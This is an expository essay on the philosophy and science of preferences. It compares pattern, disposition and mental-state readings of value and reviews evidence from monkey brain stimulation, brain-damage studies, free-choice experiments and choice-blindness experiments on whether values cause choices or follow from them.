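He could change what they need by turning up the heating until everyone is thirsty, which raises Ruth's evaluation of juice to 9. He could add cocoa to the menu, which Ruth tastes and rates at 6. Or he could force their first choice between two drinks that none of them has had to choose between before, such as milk and lemonade. Ruth rates milk slightly higher, and he adds a line to Omar's card telling Omar to take milk. On the first day he makes all three take lemonade, and after that he lets them choose.

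| Change | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Takes juice over coffee and tea | Chooses as before | Chooses as before |
| Cocoa | Takes it over tea and juice, but not coffee | Has no line for it | Tosses a coin for each new pair |
| Forced lemonade | Takes milk from then on | Takes milk from then on | Takes lemonade from then on |

Once the waiter has seen Ruth take cocoa over tea, he can predict that she will also take it over juice. He can't do this with Lena. Only four of the eight possible outcomes of her three new coin tosses fit cocoa into her existing ranking, so half the time she will end up with at least one circular triad.

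A longer card would make Omar harder to distinguish from Ruth. Twelve lines would cover all six pairs of coffee, tea, juice and cocoa, both when he is thirsty and when he isn't. To tell them apart, the waiter would then have to interfere with the mechanism that produces their choices. Changing "coffee" to "tea" on one line of the card changes one of Omar's choices. If the waiter could lower Ruth's evaluation of coffee from 8 to 1, he would change two of her choices at once, because she would then take both tea and juice over coffee.

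What the customers value depends on the reading. If values are patterns in their actual choices, they all had the same values before the waiter interfered. If values are dispositions, they all tend to take coffee over tea on ordinary mornings but differ in what they would do when thirsty. On the test reading, only Ruth clearly values coffee above tea; Omar may care only about obeying the card.

Lena's present tendency results from a past choice and causes her to choose the same way now. If that tendency is a value, it both follows from a choice and causes later ones. The choice definition is equally true of her and of Ruth, so we need experiments to learn how far people in general resemble one or the other.

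### The argument from causality

Many philosophers of economics think that the pattern reading fails because it leaves values unable to cause anything. Their argument is:

1. Nothing causes itself.
2. On the pattern reading, Ruth's valuing coffee above tea is her taking coffee over tea.
3. So on the pattern reading, valuing coffee above tea cannot cause her to take it.
4. But when economists and other people explain a choice by what someone values, they often mean to give a cause.
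5. So the pattern reading does not capture what they mean.

One response is to accept step 3 and give up the explanations. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that Pandora chooses b over a because b has more utility for her. In Binmore's view, we say she prefers b and give it a higher number because she chooses it. He thinks theories of revealed preference are meant to forecast choices, so he can do without causes. But a forecaster may still need to know the causes, since the waiter could predict all three customers' choices perfectly only until he turned up the heating.

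Another response is that not every explanation has to give a cause. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), Vredenburgh distinguishes the objection that revealed preferences explain choices by citing those same choices from the objection that they give no causal explanation. She answers both with a *unificationist* account, on which we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. A ranking of seven drinks accounts for 21 pairwise choices, so we learn something from hearing that Ruth has such a ranking. But the same ranking would unify Omar's choices just as well, and we would be no closer to knowing what could change them.

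A third response is to question premise 2. Ruth's taking coffee this Tuesday is a single event, while the pattern covers hundreds of mornings, so they can't be the same thing. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the pattern can cause Tuesday's choice. A wet week does not cause Tuesday's rain, because that rain is part of what makes the week wet. Ruth's earlier choices could help to cause this one, as Lena's do, but only through a memory or habit they left behind, and then the cause would be something other than the pattern.

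### What a disposition can explain

The disposition reading gives a more convincing reason to reject premise 2. Ruth's tendency to take coffee existed before she took this cup, and it would have existed even if she had overslept and missed breakfast. The tendency and the choice are different, so the principle that nothing causes itself doesn't prevent the tendency from causing the choice.

A critic can still complain that the explanation is empty. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep. Guala agrees that this doesn't help anyone who wants to know how opium works. But someone who hears that a vase is fragile learns to handle it with care, even if they know nothing about the structure of porcelain. If the vase has already broken, we also learn that it broke partly because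 of its own properties, and that the same knock might not have broken a saucepan.

Guala represents a disposition with a formula:

C [+ causal basis] → B

When we ascribe a disposition to a system, we say that it does B in circumstances C without specifying what about the system causes it to do so. This is helpful if the cause varies. In Guala's example, a diner named Tony once felt sick after a pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. He refused once because of a gut feeling, once because he remembered the illness and decided not to risk it, and the last time out of habit. Tony has a disposition to refuse pepperoni pizza throughout, and we can expect him to refuse it again without knowing what will cause him to.

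Vredenburgh argues that dispositions can be causes, using a model of segregated neighbourhoods that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. In her version, dogs and cats live on a grid, with at most one animal in each square. Each animal has a threshold, the smallest share of its neighbours that must be of its own kind for it to stay. With a threshold of 40%, for example, a dog with eight neighbours stays if four are dogs but moves if only three are. An animal that moves goes to the nearest empty square that meets its threshold, and the process repeats.

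If there are roughly as many dogs as cats and all have the same threshold, they end up in a random pattern when the threshold is below a third and in separate districts when it is above that. So a city can become segregated even if nobody insists on being in the majority. An animal's threshold is a disposition to make a certain pairwise choice, between staying and moving. We can change the final pattern by changing the threshold, so on Vredenburgh's account the threshold is a cause of the pattern.

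She also argues that adding psychology wouldn't always improve this explanation. One resident might dislike the other group, while another might enjoy a mixed street but not want to be almost the only member of their own group there. If both have a threshold of 40%, they will move at the same point. We could replace every resident of one type with one of the other and get the same districts. Vredenburgh thinks an explanation is better if it leaves out details that make no difference, so in this case she prefers the one in terms of dispositions.

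Psychology matters more if we want to change the outcome. Vredenburgh mentions an education programme that lowers some people's thresholds but hardens other people's attitudes and raises their thresholds. She answers that an intervention only has to be logically possible for the threshold to count as a cause. That is a fair answer to a question about causation, but a council that wants to reduce segregation has to know why people move. The model also leaves out house prices and discrimination by institutions, as Schelling acknowledged, so it shows how dispositions could produce segregation but doesn't measure how much they actually cause.

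Vredenburgh thinks that people on both sides have used "choices" to mean either one person's choice of a particular option or the pattern that many people's choices produce. In her view, dispositions can explain the pattern well, but to explain why Ruth took this coffee, we usually do better to ask about her reasons. This is partly because knowing her reasons would also help us predict whether she would choose a drink she has never tried.

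### Forcing a choice

Vredenburgh's argument relies on the idea that causes are things we could change to change their effects. The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea into an *interventionist* account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets X directly and cuts it off from everything that would normally determine it. If we push up the mercury in a thermometer by hand, the room stays cold, so the height of the mercury does not cause the room's temperature.

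Some choices cause others in this sense. If someone had stopped Ruth from turning on the gas, she would not have chosen to strike a match. Someone who favours the pattern reading might hope that preferences can also cause one another in this way. Suppose Ruth chooses coffee over tea. Offered a ticket that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads or one that gives her tea if it lands heads, she chooses the coffee ticket. The independence condition of expected utility theory requires these two choices to match. If this condition describes a causal link, one preference can cause another even if each is only a choice.

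A diagram shows what is wrong with this. In the diagram, a box stands for everything in Ruth that produces her choices, with one arrow from the box to her choice of drink and another to her choice of ticket. If we intervened inside the box, say by making coffee taste bitter to her, she would take the tea and the tea ticket. But we would have changed something that produces her choices, and on the pattern reading the box contains no preference to change.

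If a preference is only a choice, intervening on it means changing Ruth's choice of drink while leaving the box alone. Suppose the waiter grips her hand and moves it to the tea. For this to affect her choice of ticket, the diagram needs another arrow, from the drink to the ticket. She should then take the tea ticket according to the new arrow, but the coffee ticket according to the arrow from the unchanged box, so we have to remove one of the two. If we remove the arrow from the box, we have to deny that anything in Ruth produces her choice of ticket, which is hardly believable. The original diagram, in which the box explains both choices, is therefore more plausible.

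Someone could object that Ruth didn't choose the tea if the waiter moved her hand. Perhaps something counts as her choice only if it comes from the box, so we can't change the choice without changing the box. But then the supporter of the pattern reading is using the box to define a choice, and it is no longer clear how this differs from saying that a preference is something in the box.

The argument also assumes that the box settles the choice of ticket by itself. This is reasonable for Ruth, but it isn't true of everyone. After the waiter forced Lena to take lemonade, she kept taking it, so there is an arrow from her first choice to her later ones. This involves no contradiction, because her box contains a rule for copying the first choice. The diagram therefore doesn't rule out that people's choices cause their later choices, but it does show that the independence condition is a poor reason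 to think so. Nor does the diagram count against the disposition reading, since we would expect that changing a disposition requires changing something in the box.

A better strategy for the pattern reading is to treat the circumstances as the cause of a choice. If Thoma takes tea before meetings and coffee otherwise, her flatmate can change what she drinks by cancelling a meeting. This is a causal explanation that doesn't refer to her mental states.

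It works less well when two people make the same choice in the same circumstances for different reasons. In another of Guala's examples, Tony gives nothing towards a Christmas fair because he believes none of his neighbours will, though he is sorry there will be no fair. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. We can say that Tony would give if he expected others to, and that Vince wouldn't. But if expectations count as circumstances, we need to know what people believe, as the earlier argument from belief also concluded. Tony's regret also gives us a reason to predict that he would give if his neighbours did, before we have seen him make any such choice. This makes sense if his regret and his choices have a common source, but is hard to explain if nothing lies behind his choices.

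### States defined by what they do

Many economists who resist talk of mental states worry that they would have to defend a theory of psychology. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer them a less demanding kind of mentalism, *functionalism*, which defines a mental state by the role it plays. A belief represents how things are, and a preference moves the agent to act. The state can be made of anything, and the agent need not be conscious of it.

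Thoma argues that this doesn't fit the preferences in decision theory. For a single ranking to cover all her breakfasts, the options have to include details such as whether she has a meeting. Ordinary desires are much less specific. On a quiet morning she has coffee because she likes the taste, without comparing "coffee on a day with no meeting" with "tea on a day with no meeting". Her wish to stay calm doesn't affect this choice, though it would have if she'd had a meeting. So she has neither an ordinary desire nor a conscious judgement that corresponds to the preference in the theory.

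Thoma concludes that we should identify preferences with choices. She thinks this lets economists keep their subject separate from psychology and neuroscience, avoid relying on a particular theory of how people decide, which could turn out to be false, and apply the same model to people who decide in different ways.

A functionalist can claim the same advantages, because many different mechanisms could play the same role. Functionalists can also take that role from decision theory instead of everyday talk about desires, and say that Thoma's preference is the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. Parts of this mechanism can be inactive on a given morning, and she need not be aware of it.

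Thoma anticipates the view that a preference is whatever causes a choice, and replies that it explains nothing. If someone's preference for coffee is whatever makes her take coffee, we may as well drop the preference and talk about the choice.

One possible answer draws on *program explanation*, an idea Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit published in 1990. When a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, the impact of particular molecules breaks the glass. But we can also explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling. Boiling made it almost certain that some molecules would break the glass, so knowing that the water was boiling narrows down how the flask could have broken, even if we don't know which molecules did it.

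Preferences could explain choices in the same way. Suppose Thoma's flatmate has seen her breakfasts only on days without meetings, and assigns her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function accurately summarizes what he has seen, but it is wrong as a claim about the mechanism that produces her choices, because it rules out any mechanism that responds to meetings. He has therefore made a claim about what causes her choices without knowing how the mechanism works.

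This kind of explanation is weak for a single choice, and Thoma's complaint is fair there, because almost any mechanism could make someone take coffee once. Fewer mechanisms could produce a larger set of choices. The customers' original three choices could have come from stored evaluations, a card or a habit. If we add Ruth's choices when she is thirsty and her choices involving cocoa, we can rule out the short card and the habit of repeating a first choice.

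If values are just the choices people have actually made, they can't explain anything in this way, because a record of someone's breakfast choices doesn't restrict what produced them. It is less clear that functionalism has an advantage over the disposition reading, since saying that Thoma would take tea before a meeting also restricts what the mechanism could be. Functionalists call this mechanism a mental state, while supporters of the disposition reading don't name it.

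### Taking everything into account

Hausman is more specific about this state, describing a preference as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and subjective because it ranks them as the agent understands them. It is total because it includes everything that influences the choice apart from the agent's beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

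In everyday speech, we might say that Ruth prefers coffee but takes tea because she promised her doctor. In Hausman's sense, she prefers the tea, because her evaluation of the two drinks takes the promise into account. That evaluation doesn't have to be careful or well informed. It can rest on a whim, as long as it also includes everything else she cares about.

This means Hausman's preferences closely match choices, even though he denies that they are choices. If an agent knows what is available, she can't choose against her total evaluation except by a slip. So saying that Ruth took the tea because she preferred it is not much more informative than it would be on the pattern reading.

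Hausman accepts that economics would be trivial if it offered only explanations like this. He thinks its content comes from how preferences between actions depend on beliefs about their consequences and on preferences between those consequences. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the 2016 election, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing the prisons. To explain why people bought the shares, we have to mention both what they now believed about the prisons' prospects and their preference for higher returns. Yet they could choose only which shares to buy, not what return they would get.

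As with Ruth's two cafés, a defender of the choice definition can appeal to what investors would choose if someone offered them two returns. They would surely choose the higher one, but we believe this because we already think investors want money.

### Crabs and committees

Guala, who rejects both behaviourism and mentalism, thinks that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions. This is a version of the disposition reading in which the circumstances C include what the agent believes. He denies that preferences are always mental, because scientists also find them in agents whose choices human psychology can't explain. In one experiment, hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Economists likewise treat a household as having preferences that none of its members share. For example, Vince likes the mountains and his wife likes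 the sea, but their family rule is to spend half of each holiday in each place.

Hausman has accepted this criticism and now limits his account to human beings. Dietrich and List could reply that whatever moves a committee to act plays the role of a preference, and so is a mental state in their sense. Guala objects that this would be of little use to scientists unless a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees, which he thinks is unlikely.

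Vredenburgh also doubts that every disposition to choose comes from someone's mind. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit or go out of business, whatever its managers want, so its disposition comes largely from its surroundings. She borrows an example from the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that an ant's path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach itself is complicated.

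The source of a disposition matters if we want to change it. If May's students chose in a circle because they counted the respects in which each option was better, we could try to break the habit by presenting the options differently. But when a hiring committee's votes go in a circle, each member may have a consistent ranking, like Condorcet's voters. In that case, teaching the members to reason more clearly wouldn't help, but changing the voting rule could change the committee's choice without anyone on it changing their mind.

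## Experiments on the direction between value and choice

To find out whether values cause choices or follow from them, an experimenter needs a measure of value other than the choice in question. Researchers have used people's ratings, the activity of neurons, and the same person's or animal's choices at other times. Only the last fits the choice definition. If valuing coffee above tea means choosing it over tea, "choosing coffee made Ruth value it more" can only mean that choosing coffee on Monday made her more likely to choose it on Tuesday. If she rates coffee 7 out of 10 before a choice and 8 afterwards, her stated preference has changed, but we don't yet know whether she will choose differently.

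Someone who regards value as a state of mind can treat all three as imperfect measures of that state, but an effect on one measure may not appear on another.

### Neurons and juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered macaque monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how they measured the relative value of the juices. Monkeys generally prefer grape to apple. If a monkey chooses one unit of grape juice over three of apple only half the time, one unit of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. On this scale, two units of grape are worth six of apple, so the monkey should usually choose two units of grape over five of apple.

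The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer, and that of others with the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their activity did not depend on which juice was on the left, so these neurons were not just preparing a movement to one side. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) write in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that numerous studies of monkeys and humans have since confirmed and extended the finding.

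In these experiments, value is a number that researchers calculate from many of a monkey's choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes how researchers infer values from choices and then use them to interpret neural activity. Finding neurons whose activity follows these values was a discovery, because nothing guaranteed that any would. But a neural signal can accompany a choice without helping to produce it.

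### Changing the signal

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, accepted that behaviour alone can't show whether choices rely on computed values. They passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current biased the monkeys' choices predictably, which the researchers attributed to an increase in the value of individual offers. A stronger current made the choices more variable, and the researchers concluded that it had disrupted both the valuing and the comparison of the juices.

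For example, a monkey might at first trade one unit of grape juice for three of apple. If a current raised the monkey's value for grape juice, the monkey might then demand four. Like making coffee taste bitter to Ruth, this is an intervention in the process that produces choices. It is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation is.

WashU's announcement *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020) concludes that values computed in this region are a necessary part of making a choice. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the researchers could detect the increase in value only as a change in what the monkeys took. The current could have made a monkey more likely to pick a juice without changing any estimate of its worth. Padoa-Schioppa also suggested that people probably use the same circuit to choose a career or a spouse, but the evidence comes from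 monkeys choosing juice.

A later experiment partly answers the sceptic. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of two offers without affecting their values. This would be surprising if the current had simply pushed the monkeys towards one response.

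Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018) switched off the inner part in rats, having switched off the outer part in earlier work. Neither treatment affected the rats' choices between goods. Switching off the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task that demanded more and more effort for each reward, so the method was evidently working. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020) found that switching off the outer part made mice trade one juice for another at erratic rates. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region, the dorsomedial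 striatum, to make economic decisions.

The difference may lie in what the animals had already learned. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out that animals can do simple tasks without orbitofrontal cortex when they have experienced the values directly. Work with rats led Miller, Botvinick and Brody to the conclusion in their title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. If both are right, an animal might use value signals to learn what to do and then keep doing it without them.

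### Choices after brain damage

Researchers study people with brain injuries because they can't switch off part of a person's brain at will. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region that includes part of the orbitofrontal cortex, were unusually inconsistent when they said which of two things they preferred. In 2011, Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that such patients, when choosing between bundles of goods, more often violated the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, a version of Houthakker's axiom that allows for ties. No utility function that always gives more goods a higher number can fit choices that violate this axiom. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* suggests, based on results like these, that the region is necessary for consistent choice.

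These studies measure value by the pattern of the patients' own answers or choices, which is close to what the choice definition requires. But *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* argues that the earlier studies couldn't distinguish irrational preferences from variable ones. The patients in that paper chose among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and a changing ranking of the options could explain their unstable choices.

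If neurons in this region supply the values that guide choices, damage to it should make choices less stable, and it does. But apathy or indecisiveness could also explain the instability. *Economic and social values in the brain* links both to problems in this region, and a patient who doesn't care which chocolate bar she gets may well choose differently each time.

### Could the brain choose without values?

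Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain can compute values but usually doesn't. By "value" they mean a number for each option on one scale that covers everything from oranges to free time. They use Milton Friedman's example of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry but doesn't need to know any. Similarly, someone may choose as if comparing values without computing them.

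One alternative is to compare options one feature at a time, as the employer in Tversky's example did with IQ and experience. When experimenters let people uncover features one by one, people tend to look at the same feature across the options rather than finish evaluating one option before starting the next.

Another alternative comes from *reinforcement learning*, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards. Suppose four levers give one, two, three and three drops of juice. The agent keeps a running estimate of how much juice to expect from a press. It becomes more likely to repeat a press that brings more than this estimate, and less likely to repeat one that brings less. The agent may end up always pressing the third lever, so that its tendencies to press the four levers are 0, 0, 1 and 0. From these numbers we can't tell that the second lever gives more than the first, or that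 the fourth gives as much as the third.

By the choice definition, this agent values the third lever above the fourth, even though both give the same amount. It might have settled on the fourth if its early presses had gone differently. Similarly, Lena's first coin toss determined what she took from then on.

People sometimes choose in a way that fits this kind of learning. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. The experimenters then offered the worse of the rewarding options with the better of the punishing ones, and people tended to take the punishing one. If they had learned how much each option was worth, they should have taken the rewarding one, since it never brought a punishment and the alternative never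 brought a reward. Their choice instead fit the original pairs, in which the punishing option had been the one to choose and the rewarding option the one to avoid.

Hayden and Niv also question what the neurons represent. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value signal should be an input to one. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. When an experiment uses only three or four options, neurons that merely identify the options could seem to track value by chance.

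Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test that, as far as they knew, no one had tried. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they respond to a single offer of 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination.

There are replies to each of these points. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it may adjust its response to the range of values on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also reported in 2008 that responses were more stable when the alternative changed, though Hayden and Niv think most findings go the other way. In the same journal issue, Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, defended the view of the orbitofrontal cortex as a "value-making neural network". Walasek and Brown acknowledge that brain scans also show the same regions responding to money, smells, attractive faces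 and beautiful scenery, as one would expect if there were a common scale. The stimulation experiments are hard to explain if the orbitofrontal cortex only identifies juices. None of this shows that the brain computes values for every choice, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* still discusses the value theory as one account of the region among others.

Even with perfect recordings, it would be difficult to show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference. We would need a case in which an animal's value and its choices diverge, but researchers infer value from choices, so they have no independent way to recognise such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". If value is defined by choice, no such case is possible, so there is nothing to discover about whether a neuron tracks value or preference. We can still ask whether the neuron's activity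 helps to cause choices.

### Liking what one has chosen

Evidence that choosing an option can change its value goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956. He asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two, and then had them rate the appliances again. As *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* recounts, people who had to choose between two similarly attractive options afterwards rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this change the *spreading of alternatives* and Brehm's procedure the *free-choice paradigm*.

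Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that the usual explanation is that people are reducing *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who picks a toaster over a coffee maker has to accept the toaster's faults and give up the coffee maker's benefits. She can feel better about this by raising her opinion of the toaster and lowering her opinion of the coffee maker.

Another explanation is that people infer their own preferences from what they do, just as they infer other people's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe a shopper who isn't sure if she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it before. She concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again, forgetting that she had been in a hurry or that it had been on offer.

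### Red, blue and green

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the spreading of alternatives would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. For half a century before that, few people had doubted that it showed a change in preference.

Chen's example with coloured sweets shows why. Suppose monkeys seem to like red, blue and green sweets about equally. An experimenter offers each monkey red and blue, and if it takes red, offers it the rejected blue with green. If these monkeys take green more than half the time, rejecting blue may seem to have made them like it less.

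But suppose each monkey has a slight, fixed ranking of the colours, and all six possible rankings are equally common. The monkeys that took red over blue must have one of these three:

- red, blue, green
- red, green, blue
- green, red, blue

Green is above blue in two of the three rankings, so two thirds of these monkeys will take green over blue, although none has changed its preferences. The experimenter learns from the first choice that blue is probably low in the monkey's ranking, and it would have been low without the choice.

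The monkeys needn't follow their rankings perfectly. If each takes the colour it ranks higher 80% of the time, 56% will take green over blue after taking red over blue. The figure falls to 50% only if they choose at random. This example already measures value by the monkey's later choice, as the choice definition requires, so using that measure does not avoid the problem.

Ratings have the same problem. Suppose someone's settled liking for two posters is 6 and 8 out of 10, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and today she gives both a 7. If she then chooses between them, she will probably take the one she really likes more. When she rates them again, the most likely ratings are 6 and 8. The chosen poster's rating would then have risen by one and the rejected poster's fallen by one, even though her liking for them hasn't changed.

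In a common version of Brehm's experiment, people rank 15 items and then choose between their seventh and ninth. About a quarter choose the one they ranked lower. Some researchers counted these people's changes in the opposite direction. Others left these people out but kept everyone in the comparison group, which made no choice. Either way, they treated people differently according to their choices, which depended partly on what they already liked. Chen and Risen proved that this difference in treatment produces spreading whenever ratings reflect preferences accurately on average but not perfectly, and preferences at least partly guide choices.

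Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed. Difficult choices produced clear spreading, and easy ones almost none. When both items were attractive, most of the change was a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, it was mostly a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts all of these results, so researchers who had found them in real people could easily have mistaken the artefact for confirmation of the theory.

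### What is left after the correction

Chen and Risen suggested a way to measure the artefact. One group rates the items, chooses and rates again, as usual, while another rates the items twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings already given, so any spreading in the second group is due to the artefact, and any extra spreading in the first group must have another cause. In their first experiment, the second group showed spreading, and the first group showed no more than the second. In another experiment, which made the choice more important, the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

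Another solution is to ensure that the choice can't reflect what people like. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up on a screen too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second, as Izuma and Murayama explain. People still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this didn't happen when they believed a computer had chosen.

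The effect doesn't always appear. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports a similar experiment in which 44 people chose blindly between landscapes, and their ratings did not change significantly. This did not surprise the researchers, who expected a small effect that a study of that size could easily miss.

Izuma and Murayama found only four effects from studies that dealt with the artefact properly. The average effect was *d* = 0.26, where *d* is the difference between two conditions divided by the typical spread of scores within a condition. An earlier review of ordinary free-choice studies had found an average of 0.61.

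In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found a modest effect that is unlikely to be due to chance (*d* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and no evidence that it resulted from journals publishing only successful experiments. If we compared two separate groups whose scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.40 would mean that a random person from the group that chose before the second rating had a 61% chance of showing more spreading than a random person from the other group.

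The change in ratings may not all be due to choosing, however. When people face a difficult choice, they think harder about the options, and this may change their ratings before they decide. Lee and Daunizeau have argued for this kind of explanation. The design that compares people who choose before the second rating with people who choose after it can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of deliberating, because only the first group has weighed the options between the two ratings. Experiments with blind choice can separate the two effects, because people have nothing to deliberate about.

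We also don't know how long the change lasts. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that choices between holiday destinations still affected ratings two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama are doubtful, because the comparison choices were made three years after the first ones and may have differed from them in reliability. They also note that the paper reports no significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

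### Swapped faces and jam

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to reverse a choice without the chooser noticing. In their 2005 experiment, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

People did not notice most of the swaps. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that they readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and that these explanations were much like those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. They later repeated the experiment in a supermarket. *Magic on the Menu* describes how shoppers tasted two jams or teas and said which they preferred. The jam jars opened at both ends, so an experimenter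 could turn a jar over and have shoppers taste the jam they had rejected while explaining why they liked it.

These results make it risky to rely on people's explanations of their choices, but they don't show that preferences had nothing to do with the choices. Someone may choose a face because of how it looks, then fail to remember exactly which face it was. The two jams may also have been almost equally good.

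In a 2014 study of whether a swap changes what people value, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same pairs of faces. After an unnoticed swap, people were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, from the same year, reports that ratings also moved towards the face people thought they had chosen.

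The experimenters decided which choices to reverse, so Chen and Risen's argument doesn't explain a shift towards the rejected face. A person's earlier choice would lead us to expect a shift towards the chosen face. But a related problem can arise if researchers exclude the swaps that people noticed. People with strong preferences are presumably more likely to notice, so those who remain may be the ones who would have changed their answers anyway. A fair comparison would be with equally hesitant people whose photographs were not swapped.

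These experiments come closer than most to what the choice definition requires, because they measure value by a later choice. But the later choice is influenced by a false belief about an earlier one. If someone chooses the left-hand face, comes to believe she chose the right-hand one, and chooses the right-hand one next time, her mistaken memory has influenced her more than her actual choice did.

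### Later choices with money at stake

Alós-Ferrer and Granic think economists should be wary of ratings, made-up choices and deception. They tested whether one real choice affects the next, using lotteries with real prizes and without deceiving participants.

Suppose lottery A gives a 50% chance of £10. The experimenters first offer people a choice between A and a lottery that is either obviously worse, such as a 40% chance of £8, or obviously better, such as a 60% chance of £12. Almost anyone who wants money will take A in the first case and reject it in the second, so the experimenters can decide at random who chooses A. They then offer A with a new lottery that is neither obviously better nor obviously worse, such as a 90% chance of £5. If choosing something makes people value it more, those who chose A the first time should be more likely to choose it now than those who rejected it.

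In a large online experiment, people chose A almost equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it. The journal had reviewed the plan for the experiment before the researchers collected any data.

This is the most direct test of whether choosing changes value as defined by choice, and it found no change. But the first choice was so easy that it would have caused little dissonance, because there is nothing to regret about turning down a 40% chance of £8. People also know exactly what a lottery offers, so they have less reason to consult their past choices than they would with shampoo or a face. The result doesn't contradict the finding that difficult choices affect ratings, but it counts against the idea that every choice makes people more likely to repeat it.

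### Both directions at once

The claims that values cause choices and that choices change values can both be true, as long as they refer to different times. Ruth's liking for coffee on Monday can lead her to take it, and taking it can increase her liking for it by Tuesday. Chen and Risen's objection depends on the claim that values cause choices, since the artefact arises only if people's existing preferences influence what they choose.

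When value means a rating, the evidence suggests that value affects choice and choice affects value. About three quarters of people in free-choice experiments take the item they had ranked higher, and the corrected studies show that choosing, or at least deciding, then moves the ratings a little further apart. That shift is much too small to explain why people tend to take the item they had ranked higher.

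When value means a brain signal, there is evidence for effects in both directions. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex has changed monkeys' choices, and Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people's choices changed activity in the striatum, as well as their ratings, by more than the artefact could explain. These experiments involved different species and brain regions, so nobody has yet shown both effects in a single signal.

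We can ask whether Ruth already had a tendency to take coffee before she chose it, and whether taking it strengthened that tendency. But if value means choice itself, we can't ask whether her value came before the choice that defines it. The stimulation experiments support the view that something in the agent produces such tendencies. It is less clear that choosing strengthens them, because later choices changed with the swapped photographs but not with the lotteries. A better test would randomly assign people to real choices that are hard to make, then offer them further choices with something at stake. However, an experimenter can't easily control how a hard choice comes out, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic regard this problem as unsolved.

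## Whether what is chosen is good

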